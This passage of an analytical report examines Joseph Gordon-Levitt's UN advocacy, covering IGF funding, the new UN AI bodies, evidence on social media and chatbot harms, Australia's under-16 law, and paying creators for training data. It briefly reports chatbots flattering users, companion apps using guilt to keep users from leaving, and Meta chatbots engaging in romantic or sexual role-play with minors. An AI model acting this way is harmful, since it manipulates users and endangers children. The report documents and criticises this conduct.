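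The forum's trust fund is small. It received $2.42 million in voluntary contributions in 2025 and spent $1.90 million, according to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026). Of that spending, $1.17 million went to staff, $377,000 to travel and $219,000 to UN overhead charges. The fund ended the year with about $3.25 million available, enough for about 20 months at the same rate of spending. Host governments separately pay much of the cost of the annual meeting.

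The forum was therefore in no immediate danger of closing. But it cannot plan far ahead or grow, and it depends heavily on a few donors. At the review in New York, Germany's digital minister pledged one million euros, equal to nearly half of what all donors gave in 2025.

In Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association* (2025), Vint Cerf, who chaired the Leadership Panel, argued that the UN's regular budget should support the forum because this would make it more stable. Member states invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source of funding during the Assembly's eightieth session. That session ended in September 2026, and the UN does not appear to have published a proposal.

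This is a bad time to ask the UN for new posts at the Internet Governance Forum. In July 2026 the UN's controller said that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless more money came in, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if it paid nothing further. In October Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, a cut of $40.8 million, as reported in Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He plans to abolish some posts and downgrade others. The forum costs a tiny fraction of that budget, but any new post for it would have to compete with posts that the UN is already cutting. The United States, the largest contributor, would also prefer that the UN not work on digital governance.

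### Does the forum only talk?

Governments set up the forum for discussion, so the charge is partly true. It matters more whether the discussion leads to anything, and the forum's supporters believe it does. In 2025 ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, published a joint report on the forum's first twenty years. The Internet Society's *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum* describes the report as demonstrating that coordination, rather than control, has been instrumental in "driving tangible progress". Both organisations have an interest in that conclusion, because they would lose influence if governments took control of internet governance. Progress in something like internet access also has many causes, and an annual conference is unlikely to be the largest.

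Community networks are a more specific case. Local people build and run these small networks, often where commercial operators see no profit. A group within the IGF has promoted them since 2015. In the WSIS+20 outcome, member states named them as a way to make access affordable and credited them with extending connections to remote areas. Ten years of discussion at the forum plausibly helped make the idea respectable. But APC, which welcomed the wording, also pressed for it directly and has taken part in the summit process since 2002, so there is no good way to tell how much of the credit belongs to the forum.

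The best-documented example is the WSIS+20 review. Kenya and Albania, which led the negotiations, formed a sounding board from non-governmental members of the forum's advisory group and Leadership Panel. The board collected the views of companies, civil society and technical experts and passed them on to the negotiators. In the outcome document, member states also listed the results of the Norway meeting among the material they had built on. These contributions link the forum to a decision of the General Assembly, but the most important thing its supporters won through them was the forum's own survival, which is weaker evidence that it can change policy on anything else.

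Some of the people closest to the forum seem to recognise the problem. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen draw on discussions in one of the forum's working groups to argue that permanence is "only the beginning". They want the forum to produce more timely results that policymakers use more, while keeping its "non-negotiating character". After a small expert meeting on the forum's future in April 2026, Knodel (2026) wrote in *Shaping What Comes Next* that its supporters could stop trying to prove that dialogue matters and start showing what it can deliver. Insiders probably write this way because they don't have a long list of successes to point to.

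CircleID's *After Permanence, After Pretense* questions the decision to make the forum permanent. It argues that the forum was meant to stay "light, provisional, and deliberately limited", and that the decision in New York gave it a weight that hardly anyone there discussed. The forum might become complacent now that it no longer has to earn its renewal, a risk that APC's representative also raised. But it spent a good part of 2025 arguing for its own continuation, and it can now use that time for other work.

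The forum's lack of binding power has one advantage. Governments and companies can attend without lawyers or negotiating instructions, because nothing they say there commits them. In Norway, this let Gordon-Levitt criticise Meta on a panel that included a Meta executive, and any delegate from a poor country could have done the same. Such contact may influence what people later do in their own parliaments and companies, though the benefit is modest and very hard to measure.

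### The new UN bodies on AI

Two newer bodies also deal with AI and, like the forum, cannot make binding decisions. Member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create them, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess evidence on the technology's effects, risks and opportunities. Like the UN's climate panel, it may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss what to do about AI.

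| Body | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone who registers, from governments, companies, civil society and technical groups | Yearly "messages" on internet and digital policy, including AI |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | A yearly report on the evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, civil society and others | A summary by the co-chairs |

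The division of labour between the panel and the other two bodies, the Dialogue and the IGF, is fairly clear, because only the panel is there to assess science. The division between the Dialogue and the IGF is much less clear. Member states call the IGF the primary platform for internet governance "including emerging issues", and AI has been one of its main subjects for years. The Dialogue deals only with AI and gives governments a more central place.

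Markus Kummer, a Swiss diplomat who helped found the WSIS process, told Ermert that he was somewhat sceptical of the new arrangement. He pointed out that "internet governance" covers all digital policy, so the strengthened IGF could have been the central point of contact. In the outcome document, member states asked for coherence and an end to wasteful duplication, but they did not merge anything.

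The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Gordon-Levitt contributed a message. The annual WSIS Forum, a separate event that the ITU coordinates, ran from 6 to 9 July. APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes how civil society groups such as APC were active at both. Large organisations can send people to all these meetings, but a small charity or a poor country's ministry may have to choose between them, which works against the wider participation that the UN says it wants.

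The United States has opposed the UN's work on AI more openly than any other major power. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour. At the WSIS+20 review, its delegate had offered developing countries help with skills and infrastructure and spoken of sharing technology through open-source cooperation. China gives up little by supporting the UN, since neither body can tell a government or a company what to do. Its support also helps it present itself as a partner to developing countries while the United States objects.

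In September 2026 the United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could affect the technology more than anything the UN's bodies recommend. It would also leave out nearly everyone whom human-centric digital governance is supposed to include.

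On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The timetable is very ambitious, given that delegations took two years, by Ermert's account, to negotiate the WSIS+20 outcome, which contains no enforcement. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments, including one that does not think the UN should be handling the matter, to meet the deadline.

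The IGF has no mandate to negotiate such a framework, but it can discuss one at its next annual meeting, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. According to APC (2026), the meeting's theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility".

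## Is he right that engagement-driven feeds and chatbots harm people?

Gordon-Levitt's speech to the UN General Assembly on 17 December 2025 was a single argument that ran from the history of social media to the future of AI. In the transcript that Digital Watch published, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Social media began by helping people find a voice and a community. But the companies lived on advertising, which rewards attention, so they tuned their feeds to hold it.
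2. The feeds damaged mental health, especially among the young, and made politics more extreme and polarised.
3. The biggest AI companies now use "the same engagement-maximizing algorithms" and the same advertising model.
4. If market forces alone guide AI, it will do the same damage.
5. Governments should therefore give up their hands-off approach, as Australia had just done.

An engagement-maximising algorithm chooses what to show or say to keep people using a service longer. Gordon-Levitt cited no studies in the speech, but he has named his influences elsewhere. In a *Hollywood Reporter* interview at the Sundance film festival in early 2026, he credited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier with predicting the effects of free services that sell their users' attention. He also told parents to read *The Anxious Generation* by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University whose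 position other academics fiercely dispute.

### Advertising and attention

The link between advertising and attention is the easiest part of the argument to defend. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and people who stay longer see more ads. Some of its employees worried about the effects of this incentive. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause*, quote a senior data scientist at Meta who feared that pushing for more sessions encouraged the company to make its product more addictive "without providing much more value". The scientist also mentioned slot machines, a comparison Gordon-Levitt likes to make.

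An experiment during the 2020 US election supports the point about feeds. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones. The users then spent much less time on both platforms.

Gordon-Levitt also used the word "addiction" in the speech, which is harder to justify for most users. In a 2022 study, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause about 31 per cent of social media use. That is a lot of time people would rather not have spent, but it also means most use is more or less deliberate.

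### What happens when people leave

The largest experiment on quitting social media took place before the same election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27 per cent of participants money to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest money to stay off for only the first week. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards the participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

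The people who left Facebook for the full period scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If scores follow a normal bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the change was about as large as if 3.8 per cent of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

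By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook therefore did about 22 per cent as much good as a typical treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. (The working paper mistakenly swaps these two percentages.) Many scholars would call effects of this size trivial, but WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* relays the counterargument that small effects on millions or billions of young people could add up to substantial harm.

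The Instagram result was also less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

This experiment is an imperfect test of Gordon-Levitt's claim, because many participants swapped one feed for another. People who left Instagram shifted all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook shifted about three-quarters of theirs. The study also included no children, who are his main concern.

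Smaller trials have found larger benefits. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 experiments with 5,544 participants, which found that cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Chris Ferguson earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of only 0.088, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he mixed breaks of a day or two, which can cause something like withdrawal, with longer ones. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse, while longer breaks made them feel better.

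That is a good reply to Ferguson, but it doesn't explain why the effect was so small in the biggest trial, which lasted six weeks. The 32 experiments averaged about 170 participants, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect. Participants who know they are giving up social media for a study may also report the improvement they expect. Allcott and colleagues reduced that problem by having everyone quit for at least a week, although this may have hidden some of the benefit.

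### Why a small effect may not settle it

Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that critics read too much into small effects. In most trials, people who have used social media for years give it up for a few weeks while nearly all their friends stay on it. Haidt's theory is about teenagers who join young, stay for years and grow up among others doing the same. A girl who quits for three weeks may keep the habit of comparing herself with other people, and she still goes to a school where social life happens on Instagram.

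Haidt and Rausch describe a study that supports Felton's point. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average answers were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students imagined that most others on campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning they would have paid for everyone to quit. Part of the harm seems to be that anyone who quits alone misses out.

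Felton does not endorse Haidt's theory outright, and he notes that economic conditions have plausibly hurt teenagers too. If, as he argues, experiments on individuals cannot count against the theory, they cannot do much to confirm it either, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

### Haidt and his critics

Haidt and Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for adolescents and whether it caused the rise in teenage mental illness that began in the early 2010s. They call themselves the prosecution and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, accepting whichever account is more likely.

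Their case on safety is strong. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls used it for five hours or more. Depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed, so the comparison alone cannot show cause. The evidence for other harms does not depend on such comparisons. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

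The evidence on the historical trend is more open to argument. Haidt and Rausch point to studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. Another study found the same after Facebook reached American colleges between 2004 and 2006. But broadband brings much more than social media, and Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed when it first spread through colleges. These studies may show that going online hurt people, but they are weak evidence that engagement-driven feeds did. This matters because Gordon-Levitt objects specifically to the algorithms, and is happy for one of his children to make digital music for as long as the child likes.

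Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is among Haidt's best-known critics. She has followed thousands of children aged 10 to 14 since 2008. In a talk described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she said that depressed girls use social media more but that using it does not seem to predict later depression. She thinks adults in crisis are a bigger problem for children, and notes that overdose deaths among American parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. She would tax the platforms to pay for school counsellors, drop-in centres and online mental health services.

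Haidt and Rausch say that the three studies Odgers cited in an earlier article do not support her view that depression influences social media use but not the reverse. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, agrees with her that the data are mixed and the effects small, but criticizes her for leaving out direct harms. He also doubts the value of a recent study of teenagers in Greater Manchester, which found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Ingram reports in *Social media and teen mental health* that Newton objects because the researchers surveyed the teenagers only once a year and could have missed shorter episodes.

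The experts are partly arguing from different evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped.

Other parts of a child's life may matter more than social media. According to the key points reproduced in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, for girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. Gordon-Levitt is probably right that social media harms a substantial number of young people, particularly girls who use it heavily. But his claim that the feeds are causing a "global crisis"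 is much bigger, and researchers have not settled it.

### Feeds and political hostility

Gordon-Levitt also blamed the feeds for a rise in extremism, polarisation and authoritarianism. Experimental results on this are mixed. When Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts, but users of both platforms saw more political and untrustworthy material. Users' political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

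Less than a month before the speech, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published a study of X in *Science* with a different result. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that found posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic norms and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

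The most likely explanation is that the two teams changed different things. A chronological feed removes ranking, so it cuts some hostile material and lets in other material the algorithm had held back. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts. Timing may also matter. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed in the earlier experiment may have been milder than usual.

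A third experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X to either its time-ordered feed or its algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues. People who switched away from it did not become less conservative, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch changed how hostile people felt toward the other party.

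Ranking can therefore affect political feelings, at least a little and for a short time. These experiments can't show whether it has made whole countries more authoritarian, a change with many possible causes, and they don't test Gordon-Levitt's remark that the effects are often worst in developing countries. Facebook's part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, which UN investigators criticised in 2018, supports his remark. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for a week had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterwards, mainly where they had few chances to meet them offline.

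### Do AI companies run the same business?

The speech moves from social media to AI by claiming that the biggest AI companies use the same advertising model. In December 2025 this was partly true. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Google showed ads in its AI search results but not in its Gemini chatbot app, and Microsoft showed them in its Copilot chatbot. On 16 December, the day before the speech, Meta began in most countries to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads and posts to show them on its other services.

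But OpenAI sold no advertising in ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, and Anthropic sold none in Claude. Both depended on subscriptions, business customers and investors. At Sundance, Gordon-Levitt went further and said that even the new companies had "the same exact business models". OpenAI had already announced that it would test ads, and it began in February 2026 with American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic promised the same month to keep Claude free of ads. Gordon-Levitt was wrong about OpenAI when he spoke, but he correctly anticipated its move towards advertising.

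He was less accurate about the technology. He said at Sundance that an algorithm picking the next YouTube video and one picking a chatbot's next word were "all the same thing". A feed algorithm ranks existing posts by how users are likely to react. A chatbot's developers train it to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. They could adjust it to prolong conversations, but the method doesn't require that.

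Chatbots might also try too hard to please people for reasons other than advertising, which rules aimed only at advertising would not address. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot overly flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, often depend on subscriptions, so their makers have an obvious reason to keep customers attached. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something they would miss.

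### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

The best experiment so far on giving up chatbots studied ordinary assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned about half to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, using a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

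The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Stopping had no significant effect on mood or general well-being, and there was no sign that people worked longer hours without AI.

The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers think AI had replaced small exchanges with other people. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. How long people used AI each day made no difference to the effect, which counts somewhat against a theory about addictive design, although people with older accounts benefited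 more from going without it. A fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the control group, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

For more personal uses, the results depend heavily on the time scale. In another set of studies, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week. In a four-week trial of 981 participants by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, however, people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so perhaps the lonelier ones used it more. In a 2026 study of companion users, Yutong Zhang and colleagues also linked sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

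A chatbot could comfort someone tonight and leave them with fewer friends next year. The studies fit that pattern, but nobody has yet followed randomly assigned users long enough to confirm it.

### Children and "synthetic intimacy"

Gordon-Levitt is most worried about children. Fortune reported that at a conference in December 2025, he warned against "synthetic intimacy", meaning a chatbot's imitation of a close relationship. He argued that human contact helps a child's brain develop, while a chatbot offers a fake version designed to serve ads. He also compared the algorithms in AI toys to slot machines.

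The evidence for lasting developmental harm is thin, mostly because the products are so new that no child has yet grown up with them. The experiments described above all involved adults, and it would be hard to justify assigning children to spend months with an AI companion. Even so, 72 per cent of teenagers in a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, said they had tried an AI companion at least once.

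In his September 2025 *New York Times* video, he made a narrower charge with better evidence. According to Deseret News, he read examples from a leaked Meta document on what its chatbots could say to children. In one, the chatbot plays out a romantic scene with a user who says they are in high school, and in another it praises the body of a user who says they are eight, the age of one of Gordon-Levitt's children. He told viewers not to vote for candidates who took money from two new political funds that, he said, had about $200 million to spend against AI regulation.

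Reuters had revealed the document in August. It reported that the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. The rules did forbid chatbots to describe sexual acts to children, so Gordon-Levitt's line that they "get sexual with underage users" went slightly beyond what the rules allowed. But tests by *The Wall Street Journal* that April had found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors.

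Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded to the video by pointing out that Gordon-Levitt's wife had been on OpenAI's board. This was fair to disclose but did not answer the charge, since the rules were Meta's own. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

The document shows what Meta permitted but not how many children had such conversations. It still supports Gordon-Levitt's case for regulation better than anything in his General Assembly speech. Meta had written rules on a subject where hardly anyone disagrees about right and wrong, and several departments had checked them, yet they were indefensible. Gordon-Levitt drew the same lesson at the December conference, saying that companies' internal policies were not enough.

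### The Australian law

In the speech, Gordon-Levitt praised Australia for protecting young people from "these predatory algorithms". The country's law, which had taken effect a week earlier, on 10 December 2025, requires large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. It does not change how the algorithms work, so Australians aged 16 and over have the same feeds as before, and children can still watch many videos without an account.

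His description of twenty years without "practical guardrails" also fits the United States better than Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must already offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user, and may not use children's personal data to target ads at them. These rules address the problem he describes more directly than an age limit does.

The Australian regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation with more than 4,000 children and families. For its first report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), it surveyed them just before the law took effect and about three months after. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or made new ones, mainly because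 the platforms' age checks did not work well.

A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* had similar results. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. After three months, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 per cent said they had used a fake account. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

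More encouragingly, the share of children in eSafety's survey who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and parents felt less pressure to allow it. That is what one would hope to see if children are on social media largely because their friends are. But parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 became less aware of what their children were doing online, possibly because some children had started to hide it.

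In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), whose members include technology companies, most Australian parents and children said the law had benefited children's mental health. That is hard to reconcile with eSafety's finding that most families had not yet noticed any effect. People asked about a popular law may credit it with benefits prematurely. eSafety says it is too soon to judge whether the law has achieved its aims.

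Felton thinks there has been no test in which a whole generation stays off social media together. Australia could provide one if the platforms improve their age checks, but four in five under-16s there still use social media, so the test has hardly begun. The early results show that the law is hard to enforce. They cannot yet show whether Gordon-Levitt is right about the harm.

The comparison between AI and social media is the weakest part of his speech, but his case for government action does not really depend on it. Companies do tune feeds to hold attention, and heavy use probably harms some young people, but researchers still dispute how much the feeds explain the wider decline in mental health or the bitterness of politics. There is little evidence either way on whether chatbots do lasting harm to children, but a government would not need to wait for it before banning chatbots from romantic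 role-play with eight-year-olds.

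## Should AI companies pay the people whose work trained their models?

Gordon-Levitt also accuses AI companies of building their products from other people's work without asking or paying. He touched on the subject in his fireside chat in Norway and made the argument at length in November 2025 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In the transcript, which he published as *Your digital self should belong to you*, he compares people online to medieval serfs. Kings owned all the land, he says, and a serf who claimed his own plot would have sounded crazy. Today people build audiences on platforms that can change the algorithm or throw them off.

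His remedy is the principle he introduced in Norway, that your "digital self" should belong to you. An AI company would have to ask permission before using any of it, credit the source and share the money it makes. He dislikes some news organisations' deals with AI companies because, as he understands it, many are "one and done buyouts" that also forgive past theft. He wants payments that continue as long as the work keeps earning.

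At Sundance two months later he described how this might work, according to HitRecord's transcript. Each time a model produced something, software would calculate which inputs it had used, rank them by importance and pay their makers accordingly. His precedent was YouTube, which splits its advertising revenue with the people who make the videos. (For AI companies, the shared revenue would have to include subscriptions too.)

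Gordon-Levitt does not oppose generative AI. He told the Lisbon audience that he would be delighted if two 15-year-olds in Mumbai used it to make a film in their bedroom that looked as good as *The Avengers*. But if the film made money, he believes the people whose work went into the AI tools should get a share. The teenagers would need the same protection, because an AI company could train its next model on their film.

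He also pointed to HitRecord, where people build on each other's work and split the proceeds. The comparison makes his proposal look easier than it is. HitRecord's staff could see whose drawing or guitar part ended up in a finished film, but a large language model learns from billions of documents and has no record of which ones influenced each sentence.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

Gordon-Levitt is one of 18 founders of the Creators Coalition on AI, which launched in December 2025. He credits the idea to Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Other founders include the screenwriter David Goyer and Janet Yang, a former president of the academy that awards the Oscars. Inbenta's *Hollywood names unite to launch Creators Coalition on AI* reports that more than 500 artists back it, including Cate Blanchett and Taika Waititi. In his launch statement, HITRECORD's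 *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt said the coalition was also for YouTubers, podcasters, newsletter writers and the skilled workers around them.

PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists the coalition's four priorities. One is transparency, consent and compensation for the use of people's work and data. The others are protecting jobs and planning for the transition, guarding against deepfakes and other misuse, and preserving human authorship. The list does not include a price or a payment formula.

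Kwan explained the strategy in HITRECORD's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*. Creators would first unite, then build new systems for using AI on their own terms, and then fight companies that ignored those systems, through lawsuits, state laws and public pressure. They would also work with other professions, such as teachers and doctors. Gordon-Levitt said this last part persuaded him to join.

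Kwan wants the industry to slow down and get AI right, but Gordon-Levitt said he usually bristles at that idea and would rather go fast and steer. The coalition's supporters also vary. One signatory, Ben Affleck, uses generative AI in his own projects, according to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026).

Gordon-Levitt counts film studios as "creators", but studios can protect their interests in ways that a freelance illustrator can't. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Disney later agreed to let OpenAI use its characters in the video generator Sora, according to No Film School's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Breaks Down Why AI’s Current Model Fails Creators*.

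### Settlements, licences and shares

The simplest way to pay is a one-off settlement. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that some people objected that this was too little and that the judge disagreed. By Gordon-Levitt's standards the settlement is a buyout, since the authors get nothing from Claude's future earnings.

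A collective licence would provide regular income. In music, a society such as Germany's GEMA already represents many songwriters, sells broadcasters the right to play all their songs, and divides the fees among its members. An AI company could likewise pay one society for millions of works, and the society could divide the money by a rough rule, such as how many works each member had in the training data.

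Even a rough rule requires knowing what is in the training data, which AI companies mostly keep secret. The CLEAR Act, a US Senate bill that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) announced in February, would make them disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Payment and consent also conflict. If membership is voluntary, people can refuse to let AI companies use their work, but many will never join or get paid. A compulsory licence could pay everyone, but nobody could refuse to let their work be used.

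Gordon-Levitt's own plan is to pay people according to how much their work influences each output. This would reward the work that matters most, but it is much harder to carry out.

### How to trace an output to its sources

Researchers call this problem data attribution. In principle, one could train a model on everything, train a second on everything except one novel, and compare how likely each is to produce a given output:

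influence of the novel = log P(output, trained with it) − log P(output, trained without it)

P is the probability that the model produces the output, and the logarithm makes very small probabilities easier to compare. A large positive result means the novel made the output more likely. A result near zero means the model would probably have written the same thing without the novel.

This is too expensive for a large model, because each novel would need its own training run, so researchers use approximations. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a method from statistics, to modern machine learning. Their method estimates how the finished model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would have shifted if one training example had counted slightly more. It then estimates how that shift would change the output.

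Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often shared words with the output in smaller models, but were more often related to it by theme or meaning in larger ones. This is a problem for a payment scheme, because a writer could not check a royalty statement by looking for familiar phrases. The calculations also took so much computing power that the team searched only part of the training data.

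Duplication is another difficulty. If ten news sites report the same fact, removing any one changes nothing, because the model can learn the fact from the other nine, so the formula gives all ten a score of zero. Economists have a fairer method, the Shapley value, which averages each source's contribution over every possible combination of sources. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten sources to more than a trillion for forty.

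Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of one book. If payment depended on the scores, people would also publish large amounts of text online just to score highly.

In Lisbon, Gordon-Levitt said that AI companies call attribution impossible because paying would hurt their profits. At Sundance, he conceded that the necessary technology did not exist yet. Attribution is difficult, though the companies have an interest in exaggerating how difficult. But a payment scheme doesn't need perfect measurements. Music societies have long relied on samples and estimates, and songwriters mostly put up with it.

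Attribution is much easier when a chatbot searches the web before answering. Its software fetches particular articles, so the company can record which ones and pay for each use. This case most resembles YouTube, which knows which video each advertisement ran with.

### A hypothetical billion dollars

Who gets the money depends heavily on the payment formula. Suppose AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund for 100 million contributors. Equal shares would give each person $10. If the fund instead paid by use, and one million contributors accounted for most of the use, those one million would get most of the money.

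| Hypothetical rule | Each of the top 1 million | Each of the other 99 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 | $10 |
| Top million account for 60 per cent of use | $600 | About $4 |
| Top million account for 90 per cent of use | $900 | About $1 |

These figures leave out running costs. If it cost $2 to identify and pay each person, administration would take a fifth of the fund, and most of the payments in the bottom row would cost more to send than they were worth.

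If AI companies paid for training data, programmers who posted their code online might well earn more than actors, because people use AI heavily for programming. Many of the other recipients would be companies. Under US law a studio normally owns the copyright in its films, so the camera operators and sound mixers Gordon-Levitt worried about in 2023 would get nothing from a copyright licence unless their unions negotiated a share. His "digital self" is broader than copyright, which does not protect ideas, and making it an enforceable right would require new laws.

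### Fair use in the United States

American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. They are more sympathetic to a "transformative" use, one that does something new with the original. As of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

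Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup decided that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. The settlement followed from the ruling on piracy, so the $3,000 per book is payment for piracy. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought its books legally would owe the authors nothing more.

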